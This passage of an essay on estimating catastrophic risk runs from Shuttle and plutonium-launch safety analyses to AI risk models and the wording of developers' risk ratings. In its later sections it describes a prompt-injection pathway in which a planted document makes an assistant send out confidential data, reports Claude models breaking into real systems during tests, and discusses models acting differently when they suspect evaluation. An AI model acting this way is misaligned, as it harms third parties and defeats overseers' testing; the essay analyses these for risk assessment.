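Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the hearing that the historical rates did not account for advances in design or the extra safety margins in rockets that carry people. He said that when NASA did this kind of calculation for the Apollo missions, the results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study". One Apollo calculation gave a chance of success below 5 percent, according to Jones, and the head of NASA stopped the work because he thought such numbers could do irreparable harm.

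Apollo went on to land on the Moon in six of seven attempts, which would have been next to impossible if each attempt had had only a 5 percent chance. Paté-Cornell and Dillon say the estimate was wrong because the analysts used a pessimistic failure rate for each subsystem, and the pessimism compounds when there are many subsystems. For example, if a mission needs 50 systems to work and each has a 1 percent chance of failing, the mission will succeed about 61 percent of the time. If a cautious analyst enters 5 percent for each system instead, the estimate drops to 8 percent.

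Silveira had a fair case for some reduction from the historical failure rate. Feynman also allowed one, of about a factor of four. NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 required a further factor of 1,000, with no data to support it. Silveira called that figure a "design objective" and said that NASA had built the boosters to that level. NASA seems to have mistaken its reliability target for the reliability it had achieved.

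### The loss of Challenger

The panel and NASA were still arguing on 28 January 1986, when the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in the right booster and let out a jet of flame. Challenger carried no plutonium, but Galileo's launch was less than four months away.

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. He pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He traced part of the reasoning to a February 1985 NASA document that supplied Shuttle data for the plutonium safety analysis. The document stated that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability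 was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Feynman also objected to how officials had interpreted the warnings from earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded some of the seals. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep as the erosion, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. Feynman wrote that if a crack goes a third of the way through a bridge beam, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

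Feynman's analysis of the Shuttle's main engines shows how to estimate the risk of an accident that has not yet happened. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, mostly on test stands, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of the running time and three in the second, so the engineers were clearly fixing problems. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known faults that nobody had fixed. NASA management estimated 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center 1 in 300.

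### What 24 safe flights could show

Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight, so NASA had 24 successes to point to beforehand. Suppose that every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. A common way to set an upper limit on *p* is to find the value at which such a run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

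$$(1-p)^{24}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/24}\approx 0.117$$

With 95 percent confidence, then, 24 safe flights showed only that the risk was below about 12 percent, or 1 in 9. For long runs the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of flights. To support a figure of 1 in 100,000 in the same way, NASA would have needed

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.00001)}\approx 300{,}000$$

safe flights. At one a day, that would take about 820 years. The Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years.

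The same limit would apply to an AI developer that had released 24 models without a catastrophe. It would probably be too favourable to the developer, because the calculation assumes the next model is no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

A low estimate of risk can be correct without 300,000 trials to support it. Engineers can test parts separately and calculate how often several would fail together, as the Mars 2020 analysts did with fault trees. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on the quality of the analysis, and there was no such analysis for the boosters.

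The accident itself was strong evidence that the risk was higher than 1 in 100,000. The table shows how likely the Shuttle's early record was under three possible values of the risk.

| Risk of disaster per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of 24 safe flights and then a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 1 in 127 |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 1 in 125 |

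The record was nearly 800 times more likely if the risk was 1 in 100 than if it was 1 in 100,000. Someone who had thought management was probably right would have had to change their mind. But the record was almost equally likely at 1 in 100 and at 1 in 10, so it could not show which was closer to the truth.

In 2011, a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center estimated that each of the first nine Shuttle flights had carried a 1 in 9 chance of disaster, and each of the next 16, up to and including Challenger's last, a 1 in 10 chance, collectSPACE reported. According to NASA's summary of the study, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, the analysts started with the latest Shuttle risk model and worked backwards to the first flight, using what they had learned from 30 years of flights.

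These figures may be somewhat too high. If they were right, NASA would have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and would have had only about a 7 percent chance of completing the first 24 safely, as it did. The retrospective estimate also comes from a model, although one based on far more evidence than the 1985 figure.

### Galileo flies anyway

After the accident, NASA cancelled the liquid-fuelled Centaur stage that was to send Galileo from the Shuttle's cargo bay toward Jupiter. In 1983, the Air Force had warned that the Centaur would be a "veritable bomb" if a mission aborted before the crew could drain it. NASA also had to pay for an independent risk study before it could launch. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that this study covered the climb to orbit and gave a median estimate of 1 in 78 for the chance of a Shuttle failure.

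That was more than a thousand times the figure management had defended, yet the study concluded that the plutonium posed little risk to the public. Both findings can be true, because most Shuttle accidents might leave the plutonium sealed in its capsules. But with the estimated chance of an accident so much higher, the safety case depended much more heavily on the capsules. NASA launched Galileo in October 1989.

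Later estimates of the Shuttle's risk were much closer to its eventual record of two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. A 1995 study gave a range from 1 in 76 to 1 in 230. In 2005 NASA put the risk of the next flight at roughly 1 in 100, more than double its estimate from before the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003 (Broad, 2005, *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100*). NASA was still too optimistic, but by a factor of two or three rather than the earlier factor of a thousand or more.

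New rockets have failed on early flights far more often than risk assessments predicted, according to Cross and Vesely in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. The assessments usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and flight experience have removed many of the faults. Cross and Vesely propose starting estimates from the record of earlier rockets' first flights instead.

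### Cassini's pass by Earth

Cassini left for Saturn in October 1997 on a Titan IV rocket. The rocket could not send it directly, so the spacecraft was to pick up speed by swinging past Venus twice, then Earth and Jupiter. Cassini carried about 33 kg of plutonium dioxide with roughly 400,000 curies of radioactivity, about 24 times as much as SNAP-9A. It would pass Earth in August 1999 at about 19 km per second.

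NASA put the chance that Cassini would accidentally enter Earth's atmosphere at less than one in a million. Few critics offered a different figure, and most of the dispute was about how many people would die if it happened. In its first environmental impact statement, NASA estimated 2,300 cancer deaths over 50 years. It lowered that estimate to 120 in a supplement that took account of new information.

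The best-known critic, Michio Kaku, a physicist at the City University of New York, argued in *200,000 could be killed in Cassini accident* that NASA had chosen the lowest possible value at every step. *The Risk of Cassini Probe Plutonium*, an opinion piece in the Christian Science Monitor, quoted much higher estimates of up to 1 million deaths from John Gofman, a medical physicist, and 40 million from Ernest Sternglass, a radiological physicist. In Mother Jones' *Cassini Controversy* (1997), Alan Kohn, NASA's emergency preparedness officer for the Galileo and Ulysses launches, described all such numbers as guesses.

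One way to compare the estimates is to ask what dose each would imply if the whole world shared the harm equally. The impact statement expected about 5 billion people to receive nearly all of the exposure, according to AlterNet's *U.S. Launching Lethal Plutonium Into Space* (2000). The table divides the dose among that many people and assumes 5 cancer deaths for every 10,000 person-rem, a standard figure at the time. (If 10,000 people receive 1 rem each, that is 10,000 person-rem.)

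| Estimate | Deaths | Equivalent dose per person | Time to get that dose from natural background |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, revised | 120 | 0.00005 rem | An hour and a half |
| NASA, first | 2,300 | 0.0009 rem | A day |
| Kaku | 200,000 | 0.08 rem | 3 months |
| Gofman | Up to 1 million | 0.4 rem | 16 months |
| Sternglass | 40 million | 16 rem | 53 years |

Real doses would have been very uneven, but the table gives a sense of scale. It also makes the highest figure look implausible. If 400,000 curies could kill 40 million people, then SNAP-9A's 17,000 curies should have killed about 1.7 million. The studies in four countries after that accident found no measurable effect on health. Gofman connected the SNAP-9A fallout with a rise in lung cancer, but a rise after 1964 is weak evidence about plutonium because many things affect lung cancer rates, smoking above all. Grossman (2026), in *The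 Nuclear-NASA Era?*, still cites Gofman against NASA's new reactor plans.

### Why the death estimates differed

NASA accepted in its impact statement that, in an accident of this kind, a good deal of the fuel might escape its capsules as "vapor or respirable particles". In the revised calculation, according to Kaku, a third of the plutonium escaped in the upper atmosphere. If all of it escaped, deaths would triple, other things being equal. That would raise NASA's first figure from 2,300 to about 7,000, so the amount of plutonium released cannot explain most of the gap between 2,300 and 200,000.

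Fine dust released at high altitude would have spread around the world, as SNAP-9A's did, while larger pieces would have fallen within a small area. In *Speech at Cape Canaveral*, Kaku claimed that NASA had reached its figure of 120 deaths by assuming that all the plutonium would stay within one square mile, as if there were no wind. That assumption would be a serious error for fine dust but sensible for solid debris. The importance of Kaku's objection depends on how much of the fuel would have arrived in each form, which nobody could test at full scale.

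NASA's first estimate of 2,300 deaths used the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest dose carries some risk. The average dose behind those deaths was about one day of natural background radiation. Excluding doses that small would have removed most of the deaths from the estimate. Nobody could ever check an estimate that includes them, as with SNAP-9A.

**Which accident to consider.** Kaku's estimate of 200,000 deaths was for a crash in an urban area, according to Mother Jones, while NASA's was for a typical reentry. Both could be right. If 2 percent of reentries hit a city and each of those killed 200,000 people, they would add 4,000 deaths to the average, which is not far from NASA's first estimate. Kaku's complaint that NASA had ignored the maximum accident was therefore partly about what NASA chose to report. An exceedance curve like the one for Mars 2020 would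 have shown both the average and the worst cases.

The critics' estimates also varied. In an October 1997 story about the launch, CNN reported Kaku as saying that an accident could cause as many as a million casualties. The post *Michio Kaku* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights quotes that story to rebut him.

### The case for flying Cassini

Supporters pointed to the generators' record. The fact sheet *Explaining The Risks of The Cassini Mission* cites two earlier accidents, apparently Nimbus B-1 and Apollo 13, in which generators contained all their plutonium, as their designers had predicted. Two successes are encouraging, but by the same calculation as for the Shuttle, the chance of failure could still have been as high as 78 percent. Neither accident resembled a reentry during the flyby. Nimbus never reached space, and the Apollo 13 cask reentered at about 11 km per second. At Cassini's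 speed, each kilogram would have carried about three times as much energy, and the atmosphere would have turned most of it into heat.

The low probability of reentry was a stronger argument. The navigators kept Cassini on a course that would miss Earth by thousands of kilometres until shortly before the flyby, so the spacecraft could hit the planet only if a fault pushed it in a specific direction by a specific amount. Even with Kaku's estimate of 200,000 deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of reentry gives 0.2 expected deaths. To show that the expected harm was large, a critic also had to dispute the one-in-a-million figure.

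Caution also had disadvantages. Physics Today (1997) reported that missing the November launch deadline would add at least two years to the voyage, at $60 million a year, and reduce the scientific results.

Cassini passed 1,171 km above the Pacific on 18 August 1999. Five weeks later, NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California navigated both spacecraft. The contractor's software gave the effect of the orbiter's small thruster firings in pound-seconds, but the laboratory's software treated the numbers as newton-seconds, a unit 4.45 times smaller. The orbiter arrived about 57 km above Mars instead of the planned 226 km or so, and was destroyed in the atmosphere.

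A similar error of about 170 km would not have brought Cassini down, because Cassini had much more room to spare. The two missions also had different teams and budgets. But the accident matters because estimates like the one in a million come from a list of possible failures, such as a stuck thruster or a meteoroid strike, and analysts are unlikely to list their own use of the wrong units.

### When the argument itself is wrong

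Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the general problem. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they really give the probability that it will happen if their argument is sound. The argument could rest on a mistaken theory, model reality badly or contain a slip in the arithmetic. Write *X* for the disaster and *A* for the argument being sound. The probability of the disaster is then

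$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. These are invented numbers, but they give

$$P(X)=0.000001\times 0.999+0.01\times 0.001\approx 0.000011$$

The total risk is about 11 in a million, or 11 times the official figure of one in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw in the analysis. Refining the analysis until its estimate fell to one in a billion would still leave the total at about 10 in a million, because the refinement would not reduce the risk from a flaw.

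Ord and colleagues' test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create something that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at an Oxford conference spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. The chance of disaster may be that small if the argument behind the figure is sound, but the figure cannot be anyone's actual degree of confidence, since nobody is that sure of having made no mistake.

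For the Shuttle, the flight record suggests a value for the term that is usually hardest to fill in. If NASA's judgement about the boosters was wrong, a natural fallback was Ullian's raw count of about 1 in 25. Even someone who was 90 percent sure that NASA was right should then have put the risk at

$$0.00001\times 0.9+0.04\times 0.1\approx 0.004$$

or about 1 in 250, which is 400 times the official figure. A decision maker could have done this sum in 1985 without settling the dispute.

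The formula is much less useful when there is no past record to draw on. In the first example, the result depends heavily on the 1 in 100 chance of disaster given a flaw. If that chance is really 1 in 100,000, allowing for a flaw adds only 1 percent to the official figure. A flawed analysis may also overstate the risk, as the Apollo studies did. Defenders of Cassini could fairly say that even a badly navigated spacecraft would probably miss Earth, because far more paths miss a planet than hit it. Estimating the risk of a new AI model is harder, because there is no long record of comparable models and no simple physical reason to expect a safe outcome.

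A second, different argument for the same answer can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In practice, the flaws are seldom fully independent. The early Shuttle studies, for example, relied on the opinions of the same NASA experts. The nuclear safety panel's figure for the boosters was valuable because the panel went back to the flight record.

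### Learning from a launch that goes well

Cassini's safe pass gave almost no information about the chance of reentry, because a safe pass was 99.9999 percent likely if the true chance was one in a million and still 99.9 percent likely if it was 1 in 1,000. The pass gave no information about how many people a reentry would kill, because both sides were arguing about the consequences of an accident that did not happen.

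It is also easy to read too much into an accident. A Titan IV, the type of rocket that had launched Cassini, exploded in August 1998 with a spy satellite aboard. The explosion was good evidence that Titan IVs sometimes fail, but it did not test whether plutonium would have escaped. A column in Orlando Weekly nevertheless took it as proof that Cassini's opponents had been right that an explosion showering Florida with plutonium was highly probable.

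Successes can quickly rule out a high risk estimate, as Apollo's landings did, but they take far too long to confirm a very low one. Smaller events, such as near misses, can test an estimate sooner because they happen more often and an analysis can predict them. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a calculation which found that the Shuttle's near misses before Challenger, counted as evidence, could have indicated a much higher risk. One of these warnings was the seal erosion that NASA described as a safety factor of three, which it had found after a flight in January 1985, a year before the accident.

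## Estimating the risk of releasing a model

Launch analysts can test a generator's parts separately and work out how the whole will behave in a crash. AI developers cannot do this with a neural network, because nobody knows how to divide one into parts that each have a failure rate. An AI model can also do harm while working as designed, if a criminal uses it, whereas plutonium harms people only after something has gone wrong. Several research groups have still adapted the launch method to AI since 2025, and one has produced estimates in dollars.

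### From hazards to a report card

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) describe a general method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI. They have built a spreadsheet that guides a team of assessors through the method.

A launch analysis starts from the phases of the flight, but a model release has no phases, so the assessors go through the system's characteristics and the areas of life where harm could occur. The characteristics include its capabilities (such as planning), its specialist knowledge (such as biochemistry) and its affordances, meaning the tools and access it has, such as an internet connection. For each item, the assessors ask what would become possible if it were as strong as it could plausibly get and everything else stayed the same. They look for harm both from the system's mistakes and from what it does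 too well. For example, a system that plans well but misjudges side effects could competently carry out a bad plan.

The assessors then write out how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards from the system or backwards from the harm. In one example, an AI assistant answers questions from a store of documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, which the assistant adds to the store. When somebody later asks a routine question, the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker.

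To estimate how likely a pathway is, the assessors break it into steps. In a simplified case,

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{capability exists})\times P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{capability exists})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{misuse})$$

This has the same form as one phase of the launch formula. Test results can inform the estimate for any step. For example, if hired attackers got past a safety filter in 30 percent of their attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely a criminal is to get past it.

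The assessors choose one of nine likelihood levels, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, rather than settling on an exact probability. They also choose one of six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, using reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. The levels are deliberately wide, which makes the results more stable but less informative. A 17-fold change in probability, as large as the revision to the expected deaths from Mars 2020, would move a scenario by only a level or two.

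A table converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The spreadsheet then produces a report card with the highest level for each group of characteristics and overall. It also logs every scenario, with the evidence and assumptions behind it.

Launch analysts add up the risk from each phase, whereas the report card shows only the maximum, which can hide many smaller risks. If twenty independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 50, but the headline figure is the same as for a single scenario. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice this. The report card can also overstate risk, because when assessors still disagree after discussing a scenario, the team adopts the highest estimate, and the highest of several uncertain estimates will usually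 be too high.

### A ransomware attack as a chain

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It gives the most detail on a ransomware attack against a small or medium-sized company, in which a criminal gang breaks into the company's network, copies its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

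They began with the damage such gangs would do each year without AI:

$$\text{gangs}\times\text{attacks per gang}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{cost per success}=10\times 200\times 0.064\times \$0.8\text{m}\approx \$102\text{m}$$

The 6.4 percent chance of success is the product of the probabilities below. Each is the chance that the gang completes a step, given that it has completed the one before.

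| Step | Most likely value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through a public website or service | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the valuable data | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep remote control of the malicious code | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
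| Encrypt the originals and defeat the backups | 80% | 60–90% |

These values come from security firms' surveys, government agencies and expert review. Murray and colleagues checked the result in two ways. It implies that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year before costs, which they thought plausible. It also implies about $600 million a year in ransoms when scaled up to the whole ransomware business, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. So the starting point has some support from experience, as the launch estimates did from the flight record.

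There is no such record for the effect of AI, so the researchers linked each factor to one of two tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Estimators then judged how each factor would change if the gang had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The highest scores they used, from 2025, were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. The researchers assumed that the gang could get around any safeguards and that companies would not improve their defences.

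| Factor, with 2025's AI | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile | Ratio of 95th to 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8.3 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28m | $0.70m | $1.8m | 6.6 |
| Total damage per year, including ransoms | $9m | $103m | $1.7bn | 200 |

The researchers compare average damage, and by that measure AI increased it. The most likely total with AI, $103 million, is almost the same as the earlier $102 million, but the earlier figure is a product of best guesses, while the new one is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. For a model that could solve every task in both tests, the range rises to between $30 million and $2.9 billion.

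### Which link is the weakest

The rule for combining independent uncertainties, which gave the factor of 25 for Mars 2020, also works here:

$$\sqrt{(\ln 34)^2+(\ln 16)^2+(\ln 8.3)^2+(\ln 6.6)^2}\approx 5.3\approx\ln 200$$

This reproduces the 200-fold range from the simulation, so it is probably a fair guide to where the uncertainty comes from. The chance of success contributes the largest share, roughly 45 percent, followed by the number of gangs at 27 percent, the number of attacks at 16 percent and the cost at 13 percent. Murray and colleagues used a different measure across all nine scenarios and also found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty.

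By the same rule, three steps account for more than 90 percent of the uncertainty in the chance of success: breaking in, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights. To improve the estimate, researchers could start with controlled trials of those steps, with and without AI.

For comparison, the 90 percent range for expected deaths from Mars 2020 covered a factor of about six.

### Who supplied the probabilities

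There is no established figure for how well a model's performance on hacking puzzles predicts its usefulness in real cyberattacks, so the estimates rest on judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a 2025 study, was an early attempt to collect such judgements. Eleven experts started from a 25 percent chance that a cybercrime group would succeed in developing and using malicious software without AI. They thought the models of the time might raise the likelihood of success by 5 to 10 percent.

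For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their differences and estimated again. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the procedure in more detail, the nuclear industry relies on expert judgement in a similar way. The ranges cover an expert's uncertainty about values within the model but leave out uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure, as the Mars 2020 ranges mostly did.

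One scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, over weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. The ransomware figures in the table above come from these simulated experts.

For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates can be compared with those of human experts. Their probabilities differed by less than 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were sometimes 70 percent lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times larger. The human experts were also less certain. The 200-fold range may therefore be both too low and too narrow.

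A stranger problem is that the simulated experts' estimates made AI appear to reduce the damage in two of the nine scenarios. The experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI estimate, which by itself lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

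### Biological misuse

Criminals carry out ransomware attacks every day but almost never make pandemic pathogens, so estimates of biological misuse have fewer past cases to draw on. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a possible way to calculate the risk from an AI assistant. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts to make such a pathogen, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. The chance of success depends on how much time people spend on an attempt. The risk from the assistant is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it.

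The example also treats safeguards as added time. If getting around them would take people longer than the assistant could save them, the assistant gives them no real help, and experts may be able to see this without a calculation. The calculation becomes useful when the two times are close. The example illustrates the method and doesn't use a measured rate of attempts. Because one success could do enormous damage, the answer would depend heavily on very small probabilities that nobody has observed.

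### What remains unsolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) lists what the field still has to work out, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Its co-authors include Murray and Wisakanto, so the people who built the models above also helped describe those models' weaknesses.

The errors in a risk model's factors may be related, as they were for Mars 2020. A risk model with five factors has ten pairs that could be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Most risk models leave out these relationships, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If all four factors in the ransomware example rose and fell together, the range would be about 30,000-fold instead of 200-fold. That is an extreme case, but the true range could be well above 200-fold.

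AI risk estimates may also miss important scenarios. Launch analysts can be fairly confident that they have listed the main ways a rocket can fail, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI model, or an agreed test of whether a set of scenarios is complete. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk. Even a good list goes out of date as attackers and defenders adapt, and most risk models describe a single moment.

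Participants doubted that a more detailed risk model would be better, because each extra step needs another estimate and there is already little evidence to base estimates on. A simpler model may be easier to correct.

The most basic difficulty is that the estimates are hard to check, because the catastrophes they cover have not happened and records of smaller incidents are patchy. The baseline risk without AI may also become harder to measure, because once attackers use AI routinely there will be little data on attacks without it. Simulated experts are a further concern because they are built on the same technology whose risk they are estimating.

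Jackson and colleagues suggest partial remedies. Researchers can test one link at a time, for example by comparing how far novices get with and without an AI model. They can also build several risk models on different assumptions and compare the results. If the risk models give different estimates of the total damage but the same safeguard reduces it most in each, a developer can still use them to choose that safeguard.

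### What developers say at release

Developers publish many numbers about a new model, but they usually describe its overall risk in words. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its Claude Mythos 5.2 model as low, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The main concern behind such a rating is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

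In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5, changing the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the report. By September, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low" for the next version, explaining that it had become more uncertain after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. After an earlier search missed one of the cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no others as serious.

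This would be hard to turn into a probability. The low rate of four cases in 481 million records offers limited reassurance, because most of the records probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. A change from "very low" to "low" is a reasonable way to report that confidence has fallen when nobody can say by how much.

Outside testers also express their estimates in words rather than numbers. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, said it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

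### What a word commits a developer to

A developer that calls a risk "low" is describing its size and also suggesting that it is acceptable. If the developer instead puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, it states only the size, and the public might think that chance is far too high.

A developer that gives a number must also define catastrophe and state a period of time, because the number is meaningless without them. Other people can compare the number with a limit or with another company's number. They can also add up the numbers for several releases, which they can't do with ratings of "low". Ten releases a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, carry a total risk of about 1 percent a year, which few people would call low. If the rating that changed in 2026 had been a number, readers would know whether the estimated risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

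Words also make it hard to follow an argument with several steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind as "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Going by the words alone, one reader might take these to mean a 1 in 20 chance of misalignment and a 60 percent chance of mitigation, which leaves a 2 percent risk. Another might take them to mean 1 in 1,000 and 80 percent, which leaves 0.02 percent. Both readings are defensible, and the results differ by a factor of 100.

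The first of those claims has four supporting arguments, including experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Putting numbers on them would have forced the developer to consider how independent they are. But the numbers would still have been guesses, and some readers would have taken them for measurements, which is a fair reason for a developer to prefer words.

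### When a model suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently if it thinks it is in a test, whereas an iridium shell breaks at the same impact speed whether or not anyone is testing it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

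A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked whether its model did act on it. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour, and an AI judge scored how far awareness of the test had affected what the model did. In 43 percent of the tests, the score was high enough to connect the awareness with a specific choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

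If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests that represent real use, the formula for safe Shuttle flights gives 95 percent confidence that it misbehaves less than 0.3 percent of the time. But if the model suspects a test in 96 percent of cases and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 tests measure how it behaves when it doesn't. The upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in those cases is about 7 percent.

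That is close to the worst case. The model might behave the same way whatever it suspects, in which case all 1,000 tests count. It might also suspect a test during real use and behave well there too. Suspecting a test could even make a model behave worse. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the models had been told that nothing was real, which may have made them more willing to break into systems. Developers could learn more by comparing a model's behaviour at different levels of suspicion than by running more tests of the same kind.

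Tests can also understate or overstate a model's danger. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, so a poor result does not prove that it lacks an ability. But developers usually run cybersecurity tests without the released product's safeguards, which makes the model look more dangerous than it will be in most users' hands.

### Whether numerical limits should decide releases

In 2024 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed limits on AI risk, such as a cap on how much a model may raise the chance of a given amount of damage by cybercriminals. They did not think risk estimates were reliable enough to decide releases directly, so they advised using the limits to set capability thresholds and basing decisions mainly on those. Capability thresholds are levels of tested ability that trigger further review or safeguards. Researchers have since built the kind of risk models needed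 to apply the limits directly, so the question is whether those risk models are now good enough.

Supporters of numerical limits point out that a capability threshold does not measure risk, so it cannot show how much a safeguard helps or whether it helps enough. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that when the possible harm is large enough, even an estimate uncertain by several orders of magnitude can matter, and that waiting for better evidence has its own dangers. With a limit, analysts would also know when they could stop, which launch analysts did not know before 2019.

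As Jackson and colleagues note, California requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set an acceptable probability for such harm, whereas the NSPM-20 guidelines give both a size and a probability. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term.

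The main argument against limits is that they can't be applied when the estimates are so uncertain. Suppose a regulator had capped the ransomware damage at $500 million a year. The most likely estimate is about a fifth of that, but the upper end of the range is more than three times the cap. A limit on a single release would be even harder to apply, because it should count only the damage that the release adds, which might be very little if criminals already have a similar model. To estimate that added damage, the regulator would have to subtract one very uncertain total from another.

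To apply a risk limit, a regulator also needs an upper bound on the risk. Researchers cannot yet supply one, because current risk models may leave out much of the risk. The developer would often make the estimate, and would have a strong interest in the result. NASA's figure for the Shuttle's boosters shows how easily an organisation can come to believe an estimate that suits it.

The case against a numerical limit seems stronger for now, at least if the limit would decide a release automatically. A limit is useful when revisions to the estimate are unlikely to move it across the limit. In the ransomware risk model, the upper end of the range is 17 times the most likely value, so even if the model's structure were right, the most likely value would have to be at most a seventeenth of the limit to pass comfortably. A weak AI model that adds almost nothing to what criminals already have could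 pass under nearly any assumptions, and a limit would do little harm there. It would be least reliable for the most capable AI models, which are the ones people worry about.

Developers could still publish their risk estimates without basing the release decision solely on them. The estimates would be most useful for comparing ways to release the same model, such as giving it to selected partners or putting the weights online, because errors common to both estimates, such as a wrong figure for the number of criminal gangs, would largely cancel out, as in the comparison of power sources for Mars 2020.

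## Deciding how much review a case needs

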